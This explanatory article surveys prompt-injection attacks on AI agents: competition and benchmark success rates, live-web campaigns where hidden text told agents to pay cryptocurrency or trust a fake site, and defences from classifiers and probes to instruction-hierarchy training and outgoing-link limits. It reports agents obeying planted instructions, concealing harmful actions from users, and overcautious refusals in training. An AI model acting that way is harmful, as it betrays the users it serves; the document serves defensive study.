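Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.13% on agents operating a computer and 2.51% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they used records of real coding sessions, which probably resemble the material developers use in safety training.

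The averages don't show how much results differed between scenarios. The final results cover 37 scenarios, excluding four from a trial round. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in every scenario, but Opus 4.5 in only 13.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models in the competition and also helped to design it and write the paper, so they have an interest in the results. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, so nobody could go easy on a particular company's models. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

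### What the competition counted

An attack must be concealed as well as harmful to count as a success, so the success rates are lower than they would be in a test that counted only harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of these also passed the second judge. Opus 4.5 took it in about 2%, and only a quarter of those passed. Concealment matters because a user who learns of an attack can respond to it. But telling the user does not by itself undo the harm, such as when the office manager's assistant has already sent her invoice to a stranger.

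The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try a text on a model and read the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Every trial counted as an attempt, including rough drafts, so the overall success rate was 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The higher figure exaggerates the danger, since participants submitted attacks after seeing that they seemed to work. The lower one probably understates what a skilled attacker could achieve, because it includes attempts by beginners.

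Participants also had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action they had to cause and could see some of the tools the agent used. Somebody who emails the office manager doesn't know what she will ask her assistant or which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to such attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

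Calling the competition's average success rate an upper bound is a slight overstatement. The participants knew more than real attackers would, but a few of them produced a disproportionate share of the successes, and an agent facing only those few would have done worse than the average suggests. The agent also had only one turn after it read the planted text, so an attacker couldn't adapt to its response over a longer exchange. On the other hand, the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models to compare them fairly with models that lack it, which may have made them more vulnerable. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

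### Attacks that work on several models

An attack text that works on one model can often be reused on others. The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on every model. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

An attacker who practises on a weak model that anyone can download may therefore learn little about beating the strongest ones, but an attack that works on the strongest model will probably work on many others. The researchers also found a group of 63 nearly identical texts that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could adapt a text that worked on one model before trying it on the next, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

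More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation of −0.31, meaning that more capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better. A correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. With only 13 models, it would have needed to be stronger than about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the competition could have missed a moderate link. The developer seemed to matter more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones resisted better.

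All 13 models are now old, and some newer ones resist better. When the researchers ran the selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16% succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference may come from the choice of attacks, since participants had written some of them to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### From one attempt to a thousand

An attacker whose message fails can send another, so even a low success rate per attempt can give a high chance of at least one success. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 39%. With 1,000 attempts, that chance rises to 99%.

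This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they probably aren't. The competition's results provide a rough check. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or 324 in each of the 37 scenarios if divided equally. If each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of every attempt failing in a given scenario would have been 20%. Every attempt would then have failed in about seven scenarios, but this happened in 24. Participants didn't divide their attempts equally, which may explain part of the gap. But Opus 4.5 was probably also much harder to attack successfully in some scenarios than in others, and hundreds more attempts in the hardest ones would probably have achieved nothing.

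Other tests directly measured repeated attempts. On an earlier set of strong attacks from Gray Swan, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time when the attacker had ten tries, and 63% of the time with 100. If the attempts were independent, those rates would be 38%, which is close to the measured rate, and 99%, which is far above it.

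Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, showed a similar pattern when it operated a computer. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the first 30 would almost certainly have succeeded. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

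Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker a great deal, though less than the simple calculation suggests. The success rate after many attempts is usually the more useful figure for a company, because an attacker who fails once has little reason to stop.

The attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as noted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the tests Anthropic ran before releasing the model. An email that works on one assistant would then be much more likely to work on the others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. Suppose one email in a hundred works on half of the assistants that read it, and the other 99 work on none. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who happened to send the effective email to a thousand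 inboxes would compromise about 500 assistants.

### INFUSE and its higher rates

A second large test found much higher rates. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 40 longer tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. They planted 56 attacks in file names, documents, settings and the output of other programs, with goals such as stealing passwords or creating an administrator account. Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no added defence. In those runs, the average success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the records and 15.4% when programs checked for concrete traces, such as a stolen file.

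The agents' tools explain part of the difference from the competition. Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a command line that let it do almost anything on its isolated test computer. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI give the model a set of more specific tools. When the researchers repeated 456 previously successful attacks in those two products, only 102 (22%) worked. The products probably prevented fewer attacks than this suggests, because the competition's reruns showed that a successful attack often fails the second time even when nothing has changed.

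INFUSE also included small and old models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 obeyed planted instructions in 26.3% of INFUSE runs, while in the competition it took the harmful action in at most about 3% of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as steps it had to complete before finishing the user's task, much as Claude and Codex had accepted the extra equation in Howard's algebra quiz. GPT-5 completed the user's own task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would often have had no reason to suspect an attack.

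The two tests also defined success differently, since an attack in INFUSE could succeed without staying concealed. The INFUSE researchers had prepared all the attacks in advance, so their average did not include hundreds of half-finished drafts.

Even within INFUSE, some figures may be too low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears to be the most robust model, with a rate of 3.2%, but the researchers had limited how much each run could cost, and many of its runs ended early. Its rate was 11.4% when measured by the programs that looked for traces of harm. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was itself one of the tested models, and a human check of a sample of its verdicts found that it tended to miss successful attacks. The true average may therefore be somewhat higher than 19.6%.

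### Results in system cards

AI developers publish their own results when they release a model. The card for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, includes a test that Gray Swan ran with 1,804 attacks from its competitions, chosen because they worked on many models. The attacks covered 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. The test measured the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

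For Fable 5.1, that chance was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Claude Opus 5, released in July, reached 4.8% with 15 attempts. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer, where the chance with 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had also been more vulnerable during computer use than during the other kinds of work testers compared.

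These are very good results, but they depend on only five successful attacks, and five more would have doubled the overall rate. In almost a quarter of the runs, one of Anthropic's safety filters passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded once in 1,653 runs against the older model and four times in 5,471 against Fable 5.1 itself. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, so the finished products may do better still.

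However, none of the attacks were written to target Fable 5.1. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not in the competitions, because models that were included tend to score worse on attacks tailored to them. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it means the test measures how well a model resists attacks designed for other models. An attacker who adapted the text to Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often.

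Results from different system cards are also hard to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, covered in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test. Six weeks later, the Fable 5.1 card reported a rate of 4.8% for Opus 5. In the meantime, Gray Swan had updated the attacks, and Anthropic had dropped some older models from the comparison, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Most of the increase is probably due to the harder test.

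In a separate browser test, which is the one in the headline, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is a striking improvement, but a sample of 129 can't show that the problem has gone away. If attacks could succeed in 2% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would miss them all about 7% of the time. Real attackers also look for weak cases instead of choosing scenarios at random.

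| Test | What counts as an attempt | What the rate measures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's competition | Any text a participant tried on a model | Share of attempts that caused the harmful action and, in most scenarios, concealed it | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| INFUSE, without defences | One run of a prepared attack during a task | Share of runs in which planted text influenced the agent's actions | 3.2% to 41.9% |
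| Gray Swan's test in the Fable 5.1 card | One run of an attack that had worked on many models | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% to about 53% |

A company choosing a model can use such tests to compare models within the same table, but it can't compare rates from different tests. Even a fair comparison may not hold for the company's own system, because the tools, the task and the surrounding software all affect the result.

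### Planted instructions on the live web

The tests measure what happens after an attacker has planted an instruction and an agent has read it, not how often either happens outside a test.

Criminals have begun to try these attacks. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious websites that impersonated legitimate services and contained instructions for AI agents. Mascellino (2026), in a news article of the same title, details two campaigns that Zscaler found. In both, the attackers manipulated search engines so that their sites would rank high in the results, where agents were more likely to find them.

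One site looked like software documentation and contained hidden text instructing coding agents to pay about $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence, supposedly to fix an error. The site was also designed to cheat human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text instructed agents to treat it as the real DeBank.

Zscaler built an agent that could make payments in an isolated test environment and had it visit the sites with 26 different models. Four of the models made the payment, including versions of Llama and Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but no model did so when Zscaler supplied the genuine site as a reference. Calling a supplier back on a known number is a similar check against a trusted source.

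Four of the 26 models paid, or 15%, but this isn't the share of real agents that paid, because many people use the same few models and most agents probably can't spend cryptocurrency at all. Zscaler found that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site demanded, according to SC Media. Those payments may have come from people or from another fraud. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attackers had chosen small sums to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

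*AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states, however, that the campaigns caused agents to make unauthorised payments and resulted in financial losses. An AI system wrote the summary, and it seems to have confused the payments in Zscaler's test with payments by victims. The wallet provides no evidence that an agent paid, but it doesn't rule out losses, since the attackers may have had other wallets.

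Other reports show that attackers are interested. Unit 42, which found malicious skills on ClawHub, has published examples of planted instructions from the live web in *Fooling AI Agents*. In August 2026, Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Ready-made tools could matter a good deal because they would let people with little skill send many attempts, much as language models have done for spear phishing. But a tool still in development is weaker evidence of danger than one that has worked.

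The evidence from email is similar. Barracuda and Sublime Security caught messages with hidden instructions for AI assistants but reported no losses. The only people known to have extracted data with EchoLeak were the researchers who found it.

### Why nobody has a real-world success rate

Measuring how often attacks succeed in real use would require knowing how many planted instructions agents read and how many they obeyed. Security companies can search the web and count the pages that contain such instructions, but they can't see which agents visited those pages. Some of the pages may come from researchers, pranksters or website owners who only want a favourable summary. Counting hidden text would be an even poorer measure, since most of the hidden text in the hireEZ CVs contained no instruction.

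Counting victims has the opposite problem, because many victims may not know they were attacked. An office manager whose invoice was copied still has the original on file, and most of the attacks that succeeded in Gray Swan's competition left no sign in the agent's answer.

The number of attempts could matter more than the differences between models. If a company's assistants read 1,000 messages from outside every day, and one in 10,000 contains a serious attack, they would face about 37 attacks a year. At the competition's lowest success rate, 0.5%, one attack would succeed roughly every five and a half years, and at its highest, 8.5%, about three would succeed every year. If attackers sent a hundred times as many, even the most robust model in the competition would fail about 18 times a year. Companies that provide email and AI assistants are best placed to count these attempts because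 the messages pass through their servers.

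## Filtering content and training models to resist

To try to stop an AI assistant from obeying planted instructions, a company can use software that removes, marks or blocks suspicious text before the model acts on it, or the model's developer can train the model to ignore instructions from outsiders. Several of these defences have cut success rates close to zero for fixed lists of attacks, but most of them did far worse once attackers could adapt to them.

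### Removing text that people can't see

Before the model reads a web page or email, the simplest filter deletes any text that a person would not see. A good one would have removed all five instructions that Saxton hid on his council page, while his ordinary text extractor removed only two. It would also have removed the hidden invoice amount that Gibney used to falsify a summary.

To do this reliably, the filter has to predict how a browser or mail program will display every combination of size, colour and position. An attacker needs to find only one combination that the filter gets wrong. The filter can also delete useful text, such as the searchable layer of a scanned contract or the image descriptions that websites provide for blind visitors. Because it leaves visible text alone, it would have let through Saxton's sixth instruction and the forged messages that Gibney's team left in plain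 view.

### Marking outside content as data

In 2024 Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft proposed spotlighting, which keeps the outside text but makes it look different from the rest of the context window. The software inserts marks into the text or encodes it, as Nguyen and colleagues describe, and the system prompt tells the model to treat anything in that form as data. In a related method, prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it.

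Models can ignore both sandwiching and spotlighting, and weak models seem to gain little from them. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on fairly small open models in a simulated bank. Without a defence, an agent using Qwen3-14B took the attacker's action in 82% of 576 runs. The figure was 83% with sandwiching and 89% with spotlighting. On two other models, attacks succeeded in more than 97% of runs whatever the defence.

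Plain written warnings have worked better in other tests. In INFUSE, extra security instructions in the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% in a subset of runs where attacks often worked, although some models became less useful. Dong and colleagues attached a safety reminder to every tool result. With Qwen3.5-27B, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 0.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 92.4% to 89.0%. With the smaller 2B version, the reminder made no real difference (7.7% of attacks succeeded without it and 8.5% with it). A reminder probably helps only a model that is capable enough to apply it. The researchers prepared all these attacks in advance, so the results don't show how well a reminder would work against an attacker who knew about it.

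### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the assistant, that reads each piece of outside text and estimates how likely it is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the text. Developers train the classifier on examples of attacks and of harmless text. A company can put a classifier in front of any assistant, even one whose model it can't inspect.

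Attacks are rare among ordinary messages, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. Out of a million messages, 100 are attacks, and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. The share of alarms that are right is therefore:

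99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%, or about one alarm in 100

A company that receives 1,000 outside messages a day would get about ten false alarms a day and one correct alarm every ten days. Its staff would soon stop checking the alarms carefully, like the programmers who approve every prompt. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier would have to flag only about one in 10,000 harmless messages. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more attacks.

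OpenAI argued in March 2026 that classifiers don't usually catch fully developed social engineering. Recognising such an attack is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A notice that a supplier has changed banks may read the same whether it is true or false, because the text doesn't show who really sent it or whether the supplier has a new account. OpenAI gives no detection rates, but the argument is convincing for messages of this kind. It applies less to crude attacks that openly order an AI system to drop its task, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

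### Detectors that read the model's internal state

Researchers can also train a probe to recognise an attack from the assistant's hidden states. These states reflect both the user's request and the outside text, so the probe has some of the context that a separate classifier lacks.

Zhu and colleagues trained probes to detect when an agent was about to obey a planted instruction. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless cases, the probes caught between 86% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model. On Qwen3-14B, a probe caught 97% of attacks when it read the hidden states as the tool's result came in, but only 53% when it read them while the model was calling the next tool.

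These figures would be worse in a real office, because the training and test cases came from the same simulated bank and the same four kinds of attack. A false-alarm rate of 5% is also far too high for ordinary mail. If one message in 10,000 were an attack and the probe caught 97% of attacks, only about one alarm in 500 would be real.

False alarms matter less if the response to an alarm is mild. Dong and colleagues used a probe to score the model's hidden states before each of the agent's turns. When the score passed a threshold, the software began the model's reasoning with a short warning about planted instructions, and repeated it for the next three turns. A false alarm therefore distracted the model slightly but didn't lose an email. With gpt-oss-20b, attack success fell from 44.0% to 7.0%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.6% to 66.8%. When the software added the warning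 at every turn, attack success was the same but the agent completed only 56.0% of its tasks. With Qwen3.5-27B, the probe-triggered warning stopped every attack in the test and lowered task completion by 2.7 percentage points.

The probes also kept working when another model rewrote the attacks until they fooled the agent, scoring above 0.99 out of 1 on both models tested. But that search selected texts only for fooling the agent, so an attacker who could see the probes' scores might find texts that also escape the probes.

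A company can't read the hidden states of a closed model, so Dong and colleagues suggest having a small open model reread the agent's record and probing the small model instead. Probes on Qwen3-8B detected attacks on other models about as well as probes on those models did.

### The instruction hierarchy

Developers can also train the assistant itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, where a program may do anything. Operating systems solved this problem by giving programs different privileges, and Wallace and colleagues proposed doing the same for instructions. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user and then text from tools. OpenAI later added a level for application developers, between the system prompt and the user.

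Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting from the top. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one, and otherwise ignores it. If the system prompt requires answers in French and the user asks for fewer than 100 words, the model can satisfy both. If the user asks for English, the model still answers in French.

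Taken literally, this rule would allow the office manager's summary to end with tulips, because it would still be a summary, so the training has to be stricter than the rule. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore requests for unrelated tasks as well as opposing ones. The model still has to judge which tasks are unrelated. The extra equation in Howard's algebra quiz got through because it looked like part of the task.

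Wallace and colleagues demonstrated the method on GPT-3.5, and OpenAI soon used it in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and penalises a model more for breaking the rules at the top.

### SecAlign and a harmful shortcut

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trained models with examples of what not to do. The researchers took ordinary exercises, each consisting of an instruction and some data, and inserted an instruction from another exercise into the data. They paired each altered exercise with a good response, which followed the original instruction, and a bad one, which followed the inserted instruction. An earlier method, StruQ, had trained models only on good responses.

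The training then minimises this quantity for each exercise:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(good) ÷ P₀(good)) − log(P(bad) ÷ P₀(bad))])

P is the probability the model now gives to a response, and P₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. At the start, P equals P₀ and the bracket is zero. If the good response becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the bracket rises to log 4 and the loss falls. People don't have to label anything, because the software keeps track of which instruction it inserted.

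In the team's tests on a version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest attack to 8%, with almost no loss of usefulness. Simpler attacks never worked. The tests didn't include agents.

Several of the same researchers later found that the method made an agent much less useful. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and ran the model as an agent on AgentDojo. No planted instruction succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

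The training exercises had always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned the shortcut of ignoring the last instruction it read, wherever it came from. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request, so the model returned an empty answer.

The team then put about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning, and used the model's own answers as the good and bad examples instead of answers from an older model. The new version completed 84.5% of the tasks, more than the untreated model, and the attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Chen and colleagues connect the gain in completed tasks to fewer failed tool calls but don't know the cause, and it didn't appear in the other models they trained. The model could still read instructions as text. It correctly rephrased commands without carrying them out 78.9% of the time, compared with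 19.8% before the training.

However, the improved version still failed 47.1% of the time against a strong attack that uses the model's own parameters to search for effective text. Chen and colleagues state that they have not solved prompt injection.

### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist only those, so developers have begun to train models against attackers that improve as the models do.

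OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained the agent in its web browser, Atlas, to resist these attacks. OpenAI first trained another language model to attack the agent, rewarding it when it succeeded. The attacker could try a text in a simulator, see how the agent reasoned and acted, and revise the text before submitting it. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users. This attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it may find weaknesses before they do. OpenAI didn't publish the attacks' success rates before and after the update.

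Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, did publish figures for a similar method. They gave GPT-5 Mini easy tasks with one rule, such as never revealing a certain PIN, while an attacking model wrote messages meant to make it break the rule. A small program checked each answer, so the model couldn't earn a reward by fooling a judge. To keep the model from refusing anything that mentioned a password, they included some tasks with passwords that weren't secret, where a refusal counted as a failure.

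The trained model's average score for following the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. The share of prompt injections against agents that it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on an internal set, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one. The perfect score therefore partly reflects which attacks the internal set included.

The training had modest drawbacks. Scores in science and mathematics stayed the same or rose slightly, but the share of ordinary chat answers that beat those of an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users like the model's style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A version trained without the tasks that penalize needless refusals was much less helpful on sensitive requests, scoring 61% compared with 77% for the version trained with them.

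Guo and colleagues then froze the improved model and trained a new attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started low and gradually climbed. It climbed more slowly when a second copy of the model checked each answer for broken rules.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

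Seven of the defences protect an agent from outside and work with any model. The team's results for them with Gemini 2.5 Pro, on AgentDojo, were as follows:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
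| Model Armor (classifier) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the outside text must have prompted them. Like several of the classifiers, MELON stopped some attacks but made the agent much less useful. PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

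Three more of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the outside text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. The team got past both Data Sentinel and StruQ in every case. The team's attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, compared with the 2% its developers had reported on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model, and failed at least 96% of the time.

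The last two columns of the table measure slightly different things. The fixed attack was a single standard text, while the adaptive attack counted as successful in a scenario if any of up to 800 tries worked. So some of the difference comes from repeated tries rather than knowledge of the defence. But the attacks that succeeded usually didn't need many tries. The median was 13 without a defence and between 14 and 46 with one.

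Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one participant succeeded in each of the 29. Most submissions failed. With MELON in place, for example, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model. A defence can therefore stop almost every attempt and still fail against the best of several hundred attackers.

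A low success rate against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Researchers who study image recognition learned this a decade ago, when simple variations of known attacks kept breaking defences that leading conferences had published. Nasr and colleagues want developers to attack their own defences as hard as they can, tell human testers how the defences work, and make it easy for outsiders to try. Even if all these attacks fail, that doesn't prove that nobody will break the defence.

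### The value of making attacks harder

The defences still have some value despite these results. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, as long as companies don't rely on them alone. OpenAI's stated aim for Atlas is to make attacks steadily more difficult and costly. Locks and spam filters are useful in the same way, even though a skilled and determined person can get past either.

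The added filters in the table raised the number of tries an attack needed very little, from a median of 13 to 46 at most. Better models raised it more. Without any added defence, the adaptive search succeeded in every scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro but in 75% with GPT-5 Mini, where it needed a median of 58 tries. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would let it succeed in most of the remaining GPT-5 Mini scenarios.

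The best evidence that training helps against attackers who adapt comes from Guo and colleagues, who paid 127 remote workers to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after its training. Those who succeeded at a task shared a bounty, usually $510.

| Model | Tasks in which the tester succeeded | Average attempts per task | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
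| After training, with a second copy checking answers | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The testers tried harder against the trained model and still succeeded only a third as often. But the model had been trained on the same kinds of tasks, and the testers wrote to it directly instead of planting text in a web page. The training may work less well for an agent reading its mail.

The improvement appears to have continued with Claude Fable 5.1, against which attacks had a success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts, although they had not been written for that model. Progress is also uneven. Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro obeyed only 2.3% of the planted instructions on AgentDojo, which ask for harmful actions, but 74.6% of those in a version of the separation test, which ask harmless questions. Developers seem to have trained such models more to refuse dangerous requests from outsiders than to ignore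 all requests from outsiders. An attacker can exploit this by making a harmful request look harmless.

Whether a higher cost deters an attacker depends on what he pays for each attempt and what he stands to gain. A few hundred tries on his own account with the same assistant may cost him a few dollars, and the false invoices that Sublime Security found were for about $88,000. The attack becomes much harder if he can't practise, because the company's assistant differs from any he can buy, or if failed attempts alert someone. So if somebody reads the alarms, a classifier that catches one early attempt may be more useful than you would expect from its average detection rate.

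### The dispute over a complete fix

In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reached much the same conclusion earlier that month. Outside experts quoted in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) went further and called the risk "a feature not a bug". The ability to read text and act on it makes a model both useful and vulnerable.

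OpenAI has mixed motives here. The statement gives the company an excuse for future failures of a browser it wants people to use, but a company has little reason to tell customers about a weakness that doesn't exist.

More optimistic researchers can point to the rapid fall in attack success rates and to designs such as *ASIDE*, which build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee. This doesn't contradict its December statement, because an assistant could be harder to deceive than any employee and still fail occasionally. People who disagree about whether a fix is possible often mean different things by "fix". For an assistant that summarises newsletters, one failure in a million messages might count as a fix. A bank that lets an agent make payments might want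 a guarantee that holds for every possible message, like the one a parameterised query provides for a database.

No training method described here offers such a guarantee, and there is good reason to doubt that training alone ever will. Whether an assistant should follow an outside instruction, such as the payment terms on an invoice, can depend on facts that are not in its context window. Even a model that never obeyed outsiders could still be misled by false information. A forged notice of new bank details can mislead both the assistant and the office manager without containing any instruction.

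Guarantees are easier to give for the software around the model than for the model itself. In designs such as CaMeL, the agent settles on its plan before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The designs suit only some tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful.

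## Limiting what a deceived system can do

An employer who can't prevent every deception can still limit in advance how much a deceived employee can give away. In March 2026 OpenAI compared an AI agent to a customer-service worker who hands out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will falsely claim that a refund never arrived, and a few may threaten her. Her employer gives her rules to follow but expects some of the liars to succeed, so the software she uses caps the refund a customer can get, even by fooling her completely.

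The limit works equally well however convincing the customer's lie is, because the lie has no effect on the software that enforces the limit. A classifier, by contrast, has to process the attacker's text, so the text can deceive it.

### Sources, sinks and outgoing links

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, a method from software security, to find where an agent needs such limits. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email that the assistant reads. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both a source and a sink. An office has to accept messages from strangers, so it can't close its sources, and most of the useful limits apply to the sinks.

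Most attacks that OpenAI sees on ChatGPT try to make it send private information from a conversation to an outsider. OpenAI built a check called Safe Url for when the model doesn't refuse. It looks for information from the conversation in outgoing requests. If it finds any, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation before sending it, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI applies the check to pages that agents open in its Atlas browser and to searches in its Deep Research tool.

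OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the software decides whether an agent may load a link. A web address can carry private data to whoever runs the server, as the EchoLeak attack showed. A list of approved sites is a weak protection because many reputable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate program, with no access to anybody's conversations, records addresses on the public web as a search engine does. The agent may load an address that is already in this index, because it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent must look for another page, or the user sees a warning.

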